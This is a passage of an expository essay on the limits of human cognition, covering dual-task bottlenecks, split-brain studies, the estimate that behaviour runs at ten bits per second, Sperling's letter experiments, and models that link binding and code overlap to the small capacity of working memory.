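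In most experiments the first response slows down much less than this, which supports the bottleneck model. But experimenters usually tell people to make the first response as quickly as possible, and people who can share capacity between tasks might comply by giving all of it to the first. *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* therefore describes the bottleneck model as a special case of capacity sharing, in which all the capacity goes to one task and then to the other.

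To remove this ambiguity, Pashler asked people to treat both tasks as equally important, and on some trials presented the two stimuli together. With the stage times used above, equal sharing would produce both responses at 600 ms. A bottleneck would produce one at 400 ms and the other at 600 ms, and either could come first. Most people's responses fell into two such clusters. The others made both responses together, which could also happen with a bottleneck if they held back the first response until the second was ready. Pashler warned that a single study could not rule out sharing in general.

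Sharing would also have delayed these participants' earlier response by 200 ms without speeding up the later one, so even someone able to share would have had a good reason not to. In a later experiment, researchers made it more efficient to work on both tasks at once and paid participants for doing so, but the participants still did one task after the other. This makes it less likely that people work serially only because it suits them.

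There is nevertheless evidence that some of the work overlaps. *Two sources of task prioritization* describes experiments by Bernhard Hommel in which people responded differently in the first task depending on whether the response they were about to make in the second was compatible with it, as when both mean "left". The second stimulus must have begun to activate its response before they had finished with the first, so the results do not fit a strict queue. Perhaps several responses can become active together, but people can commit to only one at a time.

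The third explanation is that people could choose both responses at once but decide not to. In David Meyer and David Kieras's computer models, practised people can run two sets of rules in parallel, but a separate layer of control delays one task when the instructions or the person's own caution require it. The usual experiment encourages the delay by giving the first task priority. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*, from 2025, still presents structural and strategic bottlenecks as rival accounts. If the strategic account is right, the delay should disappear once people have practised both tasks, have equal reason to hurry with each, and can use different senses and parts of the body for each.

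### What practice changes

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) created these conditions in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*. People heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". They also saw a circle on the left, in the middle or on the right of a row and pressed the key under the matching finger. On some trials both stimuli appeared together. The researchers told people to treat the tasks as equally important and paid bonuses for quick, correct responses. Eight students took part, but the researchers excluded one from the analysis for making too many errors.

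In the first session that included both tasks, responses to the tone averaged 725 ms when the circle appeared too and 604 ms in blocks with tones alone. By the fifth session of the experiment, the averages were 456 and 445 ms. For the circle, the difference shrank from 46 ms to 4 ms. Neither remaining difference was statistically reliable, and people had practised each task only about 2,000 times. Similar pairs of tasks had produced delays of more than 200 ms in the usual experiments.

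The researchers then put the same people through the usual procedure. The tone came first and had priority, and the circle followed after 50 to 1,000 ms. The delay returned, and at the shortest gap people also made more errors with the circle. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that the instructions, rather than a fixed bottleneck, can cause the delay. But they had also told people always to respond to the tone before the circle. People took about 450 ms to respond to the tone, so at a gap of 50 ms they had to take at least about 400 ms to respond to the circle, compared with the 283 ms they had reached before. The experiment shows that instructions can produce a delay, but not that people have no bottleneck.

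It was also possible that the first pair of tasks had been too easy. People pressed a key in the same position as the circle, which may take hardly any choosing. In a third experiment, Schumacher and colleagues therefore used four positions and a scrambled arrangement of fingers, so that the two tasks took about equally long. After six sessions, the 11 new participants fell into three groups:

- Five did both tasks almost as fast as one, with an average cost of 14 ms.
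- Two had a moderate cost, about 51 ms.
- Four still had a large one, about 171 ms.

The researchers attribute these differences mainly to daring and cautious ways of scheduling the tasks. But the people who slowed down most when doing both tasks also tended to be slower when they did one task alone, with a correlation of 0.81. One would expect this if some people needed longer to choose a response and so kept the bottleneck occupied for longer.

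A bottleneck can also remain without causing any delay. Suppose that after practice a person takes 80 ms to perceive the circle and 60 ms to choose the response, but 150 ms to perceive the tone. They finish the first choice at 140 ms and start the second at 150 ms, so they make each response as fast as they would alone, although they never make two choices at once. Practice makes this more likely because it shortens the choice. Equal reaction times in the two tasks, as in the third experiment, do not rule it out, since the choices may still happen at different times.

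In 2009, Paul Dux and colleagues scanned people's brains as they trained on two tasks that at first interfered strongly with each other. After training, the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active in many kinds of deliberate control, still handled both tasks. The researchers found no sign that it had split into separate groups of cells for them. It processed each task faster, so people could deal with the two in quick succession.

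Kelly Garner and Dux concluded instead, from a 2015 study of 100 participants, that training reduces interference by separating the tasks' representations in a network of frontal, parietal and deeper brain regions. They compared each task's pattern of brain activity before and after training. Among people who had practised the tasks singly and together, those whose patterns became more distinct improved more at doing both at once. A control group that had trained on something else showed no such relationship.

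A person may both make a choice faster and come to rely less on neurons that the other task needs. Brain scans measure changes in blood flow that unfold over seconds, so neither study could show directly whether two choices, each lasting a fraction of a second, overlapped.

Practice therefore shortens the bottleneck and may let some people bypass it for a particular pair of tasks, but nobody has shown that it removes the bottleneck in general. The participants who learned to respond to tones and circles together had thousands of trials with the same few stimuli and responses. Nothing in these experiments suggests that people could work out two unfamiliar problems at once. As with Steve Faloon's memory for digits, training produced a fast, specialised skill, but the results don't show whether the underlying limit changed.

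### The two halves of the visual field

Parts of the brain work on separate material without training. The left hemisphere receives most of its visual information from the right half of the visual field, and the right hemisphere from the left half. If some of people's limits come from competition within one hemisphere, they should be able to handle more items when the items are split between the two halves.

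In 2005, George Alvarez and Patrick Cavanagh asked people to track several moving objects among others that looked the same. They divided the screen into quarters and used two at a time. *Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking* reports that people did better with two targets on each side than with all four on the same side. Alvarez and Cavanagh estimated that people could track about twice as many targets when the targets were split between the two sides, as if each brain hemisphere had its own supply of attention.

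This independence has limits. Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh (2012) note in *Anatomical constraints on attention* that earlier studies had found it for tracking but not for visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other objects. In *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*, Hudson, Howe and Little (2012) found that the two sides were not completely independent when people had to remember which target was which as well as where the targets were. Splitting the targets between the two sides still helped, but less. Each hemisphere seems to track positions largely on its own, while remembering which object is at each position relies more on something the hemispheres share. In Oberauer's terms, this second task adds a binding, and he found that longer lists impair bindings.

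In 2011, Timothy Buschman and colleagues looked for the same division in working memory by recording from neurons in monkeys. The monkeys saw several coloured squares, remembered them briefly and then looked at the one that had changed colour. Adding squares to one side of the screen made the monkeys worse at remembering other squares on that side, but hardly affected their memory for the opposite side. Likewise, neurons carried less information about a square when there were more squares on its own side, even if the monkey remembered it correctly.

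Buschman and colleagues partly supported both sides of the dispute over whether working memory has slots or a divisible resource. The two halves of the visual field had separate capacities, but the squares within each half shared a limited resource. If people are similar, their limit of about four items may be the sum of two limits of about two, one for each half. The limit would then depend on where the items are as well as how many there are.

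This could be because each hemisphere has a limited number of neurons for its half of the scene, or because squares on the same side interfere with each other by activating the same neurons more often. In either case, having separate neurons for each side relieves part of the item limit. The experiments do not show that people can make a separate decision with each hemisphere.

### When surgery separates the hemispheres

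The best evidence on that point comes from split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. With care, an experimenter can show something to one hemisphere and get a response from the hand it controls while the other hemisphere does a different task.

Separating the hemispheres can speed up visual search. *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients* describes studies in which Luck and three colleagues divided the objects evenly between the two sides of the visual field. Split-brain patients searched twice as fast as other people, as though each hemisphere scanned independently. In people with intact brains, the connection between the hemispheres must ordinarily make the two search as one.

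The two hemispheres do not search equally well, however. In a further experiment with three patients, only the left hemisphere could restrict its search to the relevant objects in a display, even when the right hemisphere was faster. There are also signs that the division is incomplete. When split-brain patients use a cue to direct their attention, they still seem to have a single focus shared between the hemispheres.

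Tests that required two responses at first gave a different result. In *Sequential Operation of Disconnected Cerebral Hemispheres in Split-Brain Patients*, Pashler and colleagues (1994) tested four patients whose surgery had cut the direct connections between the hemispheres. A light flashed on one side and then the other, and the patient responded to each with the hand on the same side, so each task stayed within one hemisphere. All four patients showed a delay in the second response very similar to that of other people. The researchers concluded that deeper brain structures, which the surgery leaves intact, must help put the choices in order.

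These findings are compatible if search and choice depend on different mechanisms. Search is mainly perceptual, and in the bottleneck model perception can overlap with other work. Cutting the corpus callosum might then let the hemispheres search separately without removing the bottleneck.

But the delay in these patients may have had another cause. Hazeltine, Weinstein and Ivry (2008), in *Parallel Response Selection after Callosotomy*, presented both stimuli at the same time and gave neither task priority. People with intact brains were still much slower at two tasks than at one, while the split-brain patients slowed only minimally. Hazeltine and colleagues suggest that patients in the earlier studies had held back the second response because the instructions favoured the first. Schumacher and colleagues explained the delay in practised students the same way, but the explanation is stronger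 here because the intact participants had the same instructions as the patients and still slowed much more.

In people with intact brains, how much the two tasks interfered depended on whether the two hands had to make compatible responses. This effect, too, was much smaller in the patients. If the tasks interfered only because the brain can choose a response for one task at a time, the particular responses should matter less. The result suggests that in intact brains the two choices interfere because information about one reaches the other. Frankland and colleagues expect similar interference when tasks share representations.

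*Dissociation of Spatial and Temporal Coupling in the Bimanual Movements of Callosotomy Patients* reports that when people with intact brains make a different movement with each hand, each movement distorts the other and planning takes much longer. Split-brain patients showed neither effect, but their hands still started at the same time. They could apparently plan the two movements separately but not time them independently.

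Researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity in one patient with a cut through the rear part of the corpus callosum while he made paired decisions about numbers. The two tasks interfered strongly, as they did in a comparison group of 14 people, but the pattern was different, and his first response also slowed. A signal that some researchers link to the global workspace normally comes late for the second task, but in this patient it showed little or no delay. His hemispheres may have processed both numbers at the same time, with the delay in his responses arising at a later stage.

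On balance, the newer evidence suggests that separated hemispheres can choose simple responses at the same time. But the evidence comes from very few patients, whose brains had been affected by epilepsy as well as by surgery, and copying a shape or responding to a light with the nearer hand requires little decision-making. If the result holds for harder choices, the limit of one decision at a time depends on how the brain's parts are connected rather than on the tissue itself.

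Patients with disconnected hemispheres can do two unrelated tasks side by side, but they usually cannot say whether two pictures match if each hemisphere sees only one of them. Other people make this comparison at a glance. A problem that needs information from both hemispheres still requires a connection between them.

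## The estimate that people run at ten bits per second

Dual-task experiments suggest that people choose even very simple responses more or less one at a time, but the experiments don't show how much a person gets done that way. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the throughput of human behaviour at about ten bits per second, while the senses gather information at least a million times faster. The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2024, and *Neuron* published a revised version in December.

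### Turning behaviour into bits

George Miller used bits to measure how well people tell tones apart. Zheng and Meister apply the same unit to behaviour in general, by asking how uncertain an observer would be about what someone will do in the next second. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is their entropy:

**H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

A choice among 1,024 equally likely actions carries 10 bits of information. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister described a typist as someone who could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

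The estimate depends on how finely the observer measures. Someone who tracked a typist's fingers to a thousandth of a millimetre would find far more possible actions than someone who recorded only which keys went down. Zheng and Meister deal with this by giving the person a task. Pressing a different key counts as a different action because it changes the text. The force and exact timing of a keystroke do not change the text, so Zheng and Meister treat them as noise and subtract them from the total.

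An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, or two words a second. If a word has five characters, that makes ten keystrokes a second. A free choice among 26 letters and a space would carry nearly 5 bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. The typist's rate is therefore

**2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second**

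Typists might be slow only because their fingers are slow. To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister consider blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, in which the competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record solve, which took 12.78 seconds, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which corresponds to 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits per second while studying. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands are not the main obstacle.

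Memory contests give similar figures, even though contestants have to remember the material for several minutes. In one event, they study binary digits for five minutes, and the record is 1,467 digits recalled correctly, or about 5 bits per second of study. In another, they memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards and recall it at least five minutes after first seeing it. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the 2018 record of 12.74 seconds is about 18 bits per second.

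Zheng and Meister collected many other estimates, some of them from the 1950s:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up | about 5 |
| Moving a hand quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally, at peak speed | about 17 |
| Reading | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Naming objects in a picture shown for half a second | 30–50 |

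The highest of these estimates is about ten times the lowest, partly because researchers allow for predictability in different ways. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites 39 bits per second when researchers analyse the sounds, but about 13 when they analyse the words. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the limit more loosely at less than 50 bits per second. He was writing for Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in fast connections to the brain, so he had no obvious reason to put the limit low.

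Most of these people were using well-practised procedures. The typist copies text, and the card memoriser usually imagines placing the cards along a route through a familiar place, much as Steve Faloon fitted digits into a structure he already knew. The estimate therefore describes skilled performance better than non-algorithmic cognition. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's cube, for example, may study it for an hour without deciding on a useful move.

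### How much the senses and single neurons carry

Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the eye from its cones, the cells that provide most daytime vision. A cone's voltage varies by about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives log₂(100²) × 20, or about 270 bits per second per cone. The six million cones in one eye could therefore carry about 1.6 billion bits per second.

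The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, has about a million fibres that send brief electrical spikes. If each fibre sends 50 spikes per second at 2 bits per spike, the nerve could carry about 100 million bits per second. The 2-bit figure may be low, since *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* derives 3.58 bits per spike from a model and cites a measurement of 3.6. A typical neuron in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires only a few times a second but can still transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does on Zheng and Meister's measure.

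The preprint tries to explain a gap of a factor of a million, which the authors call conservative. The later version emphasises a factor of 100 million, or a billion bits per second divided by ten. The ratio depends on where along the visual pathway one measures, and on whether one uses a maximum or a more typical rate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate, based on recordings from guinea pigs, that a human retina outputs about ten million bits per second. That would bring the ratio back to a million.

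The larger ratio also adjusts for predictability on only one side. Zheng and Meister reduce the typist's nearly 5 bits per keystroke to one because English is predictable, but their figure for the cones is a maximum that assumes each cone could receive a signal unrelated to its neighbours'. In ordinary scenes, neighbouring points usually have similar colours and brightness, so the cones carry much of the same information. Allowing for this would reduce the ratio, though a very large gap would surely remain.

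Flies seem to have a similar gap. Zheng and Meister calculated from measurements that a tethered fly's turning in response to a rotating scene carried 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about the same kind of motion. This is only one response in an animal that could not fly freely, but it suggests that human-like general intelligence is not the only cause of the gap.

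### Explaining the gap

One common explanation is that neurons are unreliable, so the brain needs many of them to do a simple job. Zheng and Meister reply that a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and that some neurons deep in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the monkey itself can. The brain also doesn't seem to have many spare copies of its neurons. In the primate retina, each point in the visual field is covered by just one neuron of each type, with little overlap. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field.

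Zheng and Meister also doubt that the brain is short of neurons for making decisions. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of the simple visual decisions monkeys make in experiments, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many neurons as a few square millimetres of cortex contain. A fruit fly can fly, find food, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and by their count the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

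Long-term storage doesn't seem scarce either. A person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much.

These comparisons are strong evidence that a single decision needs few neurons, but weaker evidence that the brain could make many decisions at once and use the results together. A thousand copies of AlexNet could label a thousand pictures but not work out how the pictures were related. Split-brain patients similarly struggle to relate pictures shown to separate hemispheres. The interference that Frankland and colleagues describe does not require a shortage of neurons.

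Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to the change from parallel to serial processing. The retina has a million outputs, and the first visual area of the cortex has about 10,000 modules that each analyse a small patch of the scene. The psychological refractory period suggests that deliberate thought, by contrast, follows one strand at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine lines of play one after another, although examining many at once would give them a great advantage.

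Zheng and Meister accept that calling thought serial does not explain why it is serial. Serial thinking may also not account for the whole gap between the speed of the senses and the speed of thought. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. By his figures, the senses would still be 100,000 times faster than those thoughts combined.

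Zheng and Meister explain the restriction itself with the idea that thought inherited it from nervous systems that evolved to steer a body. In their version, people navigate among ideas much as a simple sea creature steers towards food. As evidence, they mention that parts of the cerebellum, a region long associated with movement, also serve cognition, and that memory champions turn lists of digits into imagined walks. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the restriction persists in modern brains.

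Zheng and Meister do not expect machines to share the limit. In StarCraft tournaments against people, organisers have to restrict programs to a rate of action that humans can sustain. This shows that a system can choose actions in a complicated game much faster than people can. But these programs are not general minds, so their speed does not settle whether a general mind could be as fast.

Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain may need its billions of neurons to switch quickly between small tasks, though they call part of this idea very speculative. Making tea, for example, takes about 45 small tasks, and each needs different sensory information and different movements. If the idea is right, flexibility requires many neurons even though each task is simple, which fits the view that people give up some other kind of capacity in exchange for generality.

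### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski later developed the objection in a published Comment, arguing, according to Xie and Alanwar, that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput.

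This also makes it less puzzling that slow behaviour needs so many neurons, since many of them may be doing fast work that the estimate leaves out. Zheng and Meister's own rule implies that small ankle corrections should count when the task is to stay upright, so their claim about the throughput of a whole human being is too broad. But Sauerbrei told the newspaper that their case was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, and the argument about general minds concerns only deliberate thought.

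Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a similar distinction with a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver may choose a new turn or sequence only a few times a second, while the hands make many precise adjustments to carry it out. The ten-bit estimate covers only the choices. Jiang adds that people may form plans faster than they can express them, and that nobody yet knows how much faster.

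Zheng and Meister think that this impression of a richer inner life is an illusion. They say that because a person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, it feels possible to do all of them at once. They predict that even a brain implant with very many electrodes would let its user communicate at only about 10 bits per second. The implants they describe were slower than ordinary typing, so they could not test this prediction. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute.

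The rate also appears to vary with the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a moving target by hand. They argue that following predictable motion takes almost no real-time processing, so the information people process should be measured by the surprises they correct for. This amount rose as the task became harder. The result contradicts the older view, based on simple choices between lamps or keys, that people process information at a fixed rate. It is compatible with an upper limit, since people may work below that limit when a task is easy.

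A deeper problem is that entropy measures how many outcomes a person chooses among, not how much thinking the choice takes. Jurors may deliberate for a week over a verdict of guilty or not guilty, which carries at most one bit. The product of 347 and 682 has six digits, or about 20 bits if the digits are treated as random. Someone who copies those digits in two seconds works at 10 bits per second, but someone who takes two minutes to calculate them mentally works at about 0.17. By this measure, copying is 60 times faster, although the arithmetic takes many more steps.

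The same is true of computers. A program that tests whether a large number is prime may perform millions of operations to produce a one-bit answer. Counting the bits in a language model's output would therefore not measure how much computation it had done either. Ten bits per second is a reasonable estimate of how fast people turn information into deliberate actions, but we cannot infer from it how many steps of thought a person completes in a second, how many items each step uses, or whether another mind could do the steps faster.

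### Whether people see more than they can report

People usually feel that they see a whole scene in detail, which would be hard to do at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also call this feeling an illusion. A reader who fixes their eyes on one letter of this line can recognise only a few letters on either side. The rest seems sharp because they can look at any part of it whenever they want.

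The brain may also take in fine detail without awareness. Zheng and Meister consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganises to suit what they see. If the stripes restrict the orientations a kitten sees from 360 degrees to 40, learning this takes only log₂(360/40), or about 3 bits. That is a good answer for one kind of unconscious learning, but other kinds might need more bits.

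They also argue that nobody can directly test whether the brain takes in information faster than it can be read out, because behaviour is the only evidence. In 1960, George Sperling had found a way to test this over short periods. He showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for all the letters, they could report only four or five, but many said they had seen more and that the letters faded while they were answering.

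Sperling then asked people to report only one row. A high, medium or low tone indicated which one just after the letters had disappeared, so they could not prepare by looking at a single row. They reported about three of the row's four letters. Since they could do this for any row, about nine of the 12 letters must have been available when the tone sounded. When Sperling delayed the tone by a second, most of the advantage over reporting all the letters was gone.

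A letter that could be any of 20 consonants carries 4.3 bits, so people had about 39 bits available just after the letters disappeared, but they reported only about 13 on each trial. Averaged over a few seconds, those 13 bits still fit Zheng and Meister's estimate. The results also show that people can briefly hold much more information than their behaviour reveals, and that they lose most of it because they can't transfer it to a more lasting form before it fades.

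The philosopher Ned Block used Sperling's experiment to argue that experience is richer than access, where access means being able to report a content, reason with it and use it to guide action. The participants said that they saw all the letters, and Block thinks we should believe them. On his view, they consciously saw the particular shapes of nearly all the letters but could transfer only about four to working memory.

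Block also relied on a 2003 experiment by Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme. People saw eight rectangles, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, and had to say whether one had changed orientation. They remembered about four. But if a cue during the blank interval pointed to the rectangle that might change, they performed as though they remembered six or seven, even when the cue came more than a second after the first display disappeared.

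Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher replied in 2016, in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, that people see more than a handful of objects but much less than they think they do. A glance gives a person detail about a few objects and a summary of everything else, such as the average colour of a crowd of dots or the general impression of a forest. Sperling's participants could therefore have known there were letters everywhere without consciously seeing the shape of each one. The tone would then have directed their attention to information the brain still held, making them conscious of some of the letters.

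Later experiments support part of this reply. In 2009, Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider put altered letters among the real ones in displays like Sperling's, and people often took them for ordinary letters. In 2020, Cohen and two colleagues let people look around scenes in virtual reality and gradually removed the colour from everything outside the centre of their gaze. Almost a third of them did not notice when less than 5% of the display still had colour.

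Block could answer that people may experience a detail without noticing or remembering it. This is hard to refute because any test of experience depends on what people can report. The experiments are better evidence that people overestimate how much they see than that they see only a summary. But even on Block's account, Sperling's participants could not have compared or reasoned about all 12 letters at once. A richer experience would help them solve a new problem only if more of it reached working memory.

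## The argument that any mind that generalises has a small capacity

Frankland and colleagues trace the small size of working memory to the way a general mind represents things. Suppose someone's brain has separate groups of neurons for red, blue, squares and circles. Seeing a red square and a blue circle activates all four groups, but so does seeing a red circle and a blue square, so this activity does not show which scene the person is seeing.

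This is the *binding problem*. The activity does not link each colour to its shape, and such links are the bindings that Oberauer studied. The same problem arises in language. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so an unordered list of those words would not show who bit whom.

### Compositional and conjunctive codes

A compositional code represents things by recombining reusable features, such as red and square. A conjunctive code gives each combination its own code, so one group of neurons responds only to red squares and another only to blue circles. A brain with a conjunctive code has no binding problem, because different combinations activate different groups.

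The drawback of conjunctive coding is the number of codes it needs. To represent every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions, a compositional scheme needs 30 codes and a conjunctive scheme needs 1,000. With six such properties, the numbers are 60 and a million. The experience a learner needs grows in the same way.

Reusable features also let people represent combinations they have never seen. Someone with a purely conjunctive code would need a new representation for the first red triangle they saw, and nothing in that representation would connect it to other red things or other triangles.

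People generalise further by giving similar features similar codes. In an example from Frankland and colleagues, someone who knows that red berries are poisonous might wisely avoid orange berries too, but has less reason to avoid blue ones. Codes that preserve similarity are called *semantic* codes. However, reusable features do not guarantee good generalisation. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, note that researchers still do not know exactly when such features are enough.

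### How close together the codes are

The features that make generalisation possible also make items resemble one another. To measure this resemblance, Frankland and colleagues treat each item's code as a string of bits and count the positions at which two strings differ. For example, 1011 and 1001 are one bit apart. The further apart two codes are, the more bits can go wrong before a system mistakes one for the other.

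If a system has N codes that are each K bits long, a result called the Singleton bound limits how far apart the closest two can be:

**greatest possible minimum distance = K − log₂(N) + 1**

For 1,000 codes of 1,000 bits, this gives 1,000 − 10 + 1, or about 991 bits.

Now suppose that the system describes each item by ten independent properties and gives each property 100 of the 1,000 bits. Two values per property are enough for about 1,000 items, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Two items that share nine properties can differ only in the 100 bits for the tenth. With D properties, the formula that Frankland and colleagues give for the minimum distance is

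**K/D − log₂(N^(1/D))**

which comes to about 99 bits here. Adding 1, as in the Singleton bound, would make it 100. The distance between the closest codes has apparently fallen by a factor of ten.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Singleton bound is only an upper limit and binary codes like these cannot reach it. Each position holds either a 0 or a 1, so only about half of all pairs of codes can differ there. So 1,000 codes of this length cannot all be more than about 500 bits apart, and the fairer comparison is between 500 bits and 100.

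The formula also describes only the closest pair. Two items chosen at random from the ten-property code differ in about five properties, so they are about 500 bits apart. A compositional code makes some pairs very similar without pushing all the items together.

Semantic codes can bring items even closer together. If a system spreads 1,000 tones evenly along a single scale of pitch and gives each a 1,000-bit code, neighbouring tones may differ by only one bit. A single error could then turn one tone into the next.

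Frankland and colleagues estimate the effect of such errors by supposing that each bit has a small probability p of flipping. If the closest codes are d bits apart, the system can always correct up to t errors, where t is (d − 1)/2 rounded down. They calculate the chance of a mistake as the chance that more than t bits flip:

**P(error) = Σ C(K, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(K − k), for k from t + 1 to K**

Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the K bits flip. At a distance of 100 bits, the system can always correct up to 49 errors. If 5% of the bits flip, a 1,000-bit code will have about 50 errors, and the formula gives a failure rate of about one half. At a distance of 500 bits, the system can correct up to 249 errors and would almost never fail.

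But the formula is too pessimistic about the ten-property code. Two items that differ in one property can be confused only if at least 50 of that property's 100 bits flip, which almost never happens when 5% of bits flip overall. The calculation shows that structured codes leave less room for error, but not that a mind using them could hold only a few items.

### Why more items cause more confusion

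Frankland and colleagues simulated an agent in a simple world to connect overlap with the number of items. Each item had two properties, such as colour and position, with 256 possible values each, giving 65,536 combinations. The similarity between two values fell exponentially with the distance between them. The researchers varied how quickly it fell and gave the agent two tests.

The similarity test measured generalisation. The agent received two items and a probe, and had to choose the item closer to the probe on one property. In the identification test, it held a set of items, was given one property of an item, such as its position, and had to report the other, such as its colour.

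When similarity fell off very quickly, the agent identified items almost perfectly, even in a set of 256. But it did badly on the similarity test, because anything not very close to the probe seemed about equally different from it. When similarity fell off more slowly, the agent generalised better but confused more items, and its performance dropped most sharply with large sets. Whatever the size of the set, the information it conveyed about the right item fell towards about 3 bits or less, and 3 bits is enough to tell eight items apart.

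Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Bound by Semanticity*, proved a related trade-off mathematically. Frankland, Webb, Lewis and Cohen are among the authors. In their simplest model, the system treats two stimuli as similar if they lie within a certain distance of each other and as completely different otherwise. Let b be the proportion of all stimuli that lie within this distance of a given one. If stimuli are spread evenly, the chance of correctly choosing which of two items is closer to a probe is

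**½ + b − b²**

and the chance of correctly identifying one of n items is

**[1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb)**

The second formula reflects how many items the system cannot tell apart. If two other items lie within the critical distance of the probe, the system picks at random among three and is right a third of the time. The table shows what the formulas give for three values of b.

| Proportion of stimuli that seem similar (b) | Choosing the closer of two | Identifying one of 4 | Identifying one of 8 | Identifying one of 40 |
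|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 47% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 86% | 71% | 25% |
| 1% | 51% | 99% | 97% | 83% |

Guessing would give 50% in the second column. The system generalises best when half of all stimuli seem similar to any given one, but it can then barely tell four items apart. With many items, its accuracy is inversely proportional to their number. But the item limit also depends heavily on b. A system that gave up much of its ability to judge similarity could identify one of 40 items fairly well.

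Nurisso and colleagues then trained a small neural network to represent 50 stimuli with ten internal units. When they trained it only to reproduce its input, it got better at identifying stimuli but not at judging their similarity. When they trained it to judge similarity, it improved at both tasks until it reached a boundary, then got better at identification and worse at judging similarity. They also trained an image-recognition network on photographs of birds. The more weight they gave to evolutionary relationships between species, the worse the network became at telling the species apart.

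These results are evidence for a trade-off in some learning systems. However, Nurisso and colleagues say that their theory covers only non-compositional representations, so it does not apply directly to the code that causes the binding problem. They also say that nobody has yet shown the trade-off in large models that handle language and images.

### Memory, tones and counting

Frankland and colleagues built a more detailed model to test whether overlapping codes could produce the limits that Miller found in people. The model uses a Hopfield network, a kind of neural network that stores patterns and can complete a pattern from a part of it. To remember a display of coloured squares, it works as follows:

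1. The network represents each colour and each position as a pattern of active and inactive nodes, with similar patterns for similar values. The researchers based these patterns on grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of where they are.
2. For each square, the network adjusts the connections between its nodes to record which colour goes with which position. It stores all the squares in the same set of connections.
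3. At the test, the network receives one position. Its activity changes step by step until it settles, and the researchers read off the colour whose code is closest to the final state.

The connections bind the features, but storing each new square alters the connections that store the others. Squares with similar colours or positions interfere with each other most.

The model's memory was almost perfect for three or four squares and declined steeply beyond that, much like people's memory in Luck and Vogel's experiments. Its memory for each square also became less precise as squares were added. One mechanism can thus reproduce both the findings that psychologists have used to support fixed slots and those they have used to support a divisible resource.

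In the absolute-judgment task, the network stored pairs of tones and numbers, then received a tone and had to recover its number. Its answers conveyed about 2.5 bits, close to the human figure, and spreading the tones over a wider range made little difference. Like people, the network identified tones in the middle of a range less precisely when the other tones in the set were far away, near the extremes of hearing.

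The researchers tested number estimation with displays of dots. People can count three or four dots at a glance, but they become slower and less accurate with more. The network made almost no errors with up to three dots and more errors after that. The number of steps it took to settle stayed nearly constant up to three dots and then rose, much as human response times do.

The last test does not show how a person arrives at a number. The researchers stored the correct count along with the positions of the dots, as if the network had already counted them one by one, so its errors come from confusion when it retrieves the answer.

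The fits to data are still impressive, because Frankland and colleagues based the sizes of the codes on how finely people can distinguish positions, colours and tones, rather than choosing whichever code gave a memory limit of four. But in an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that the exact results depend on these sizes. The model can therefore explain why people have similar limits in several tasks without implying that every mind has the same limit.

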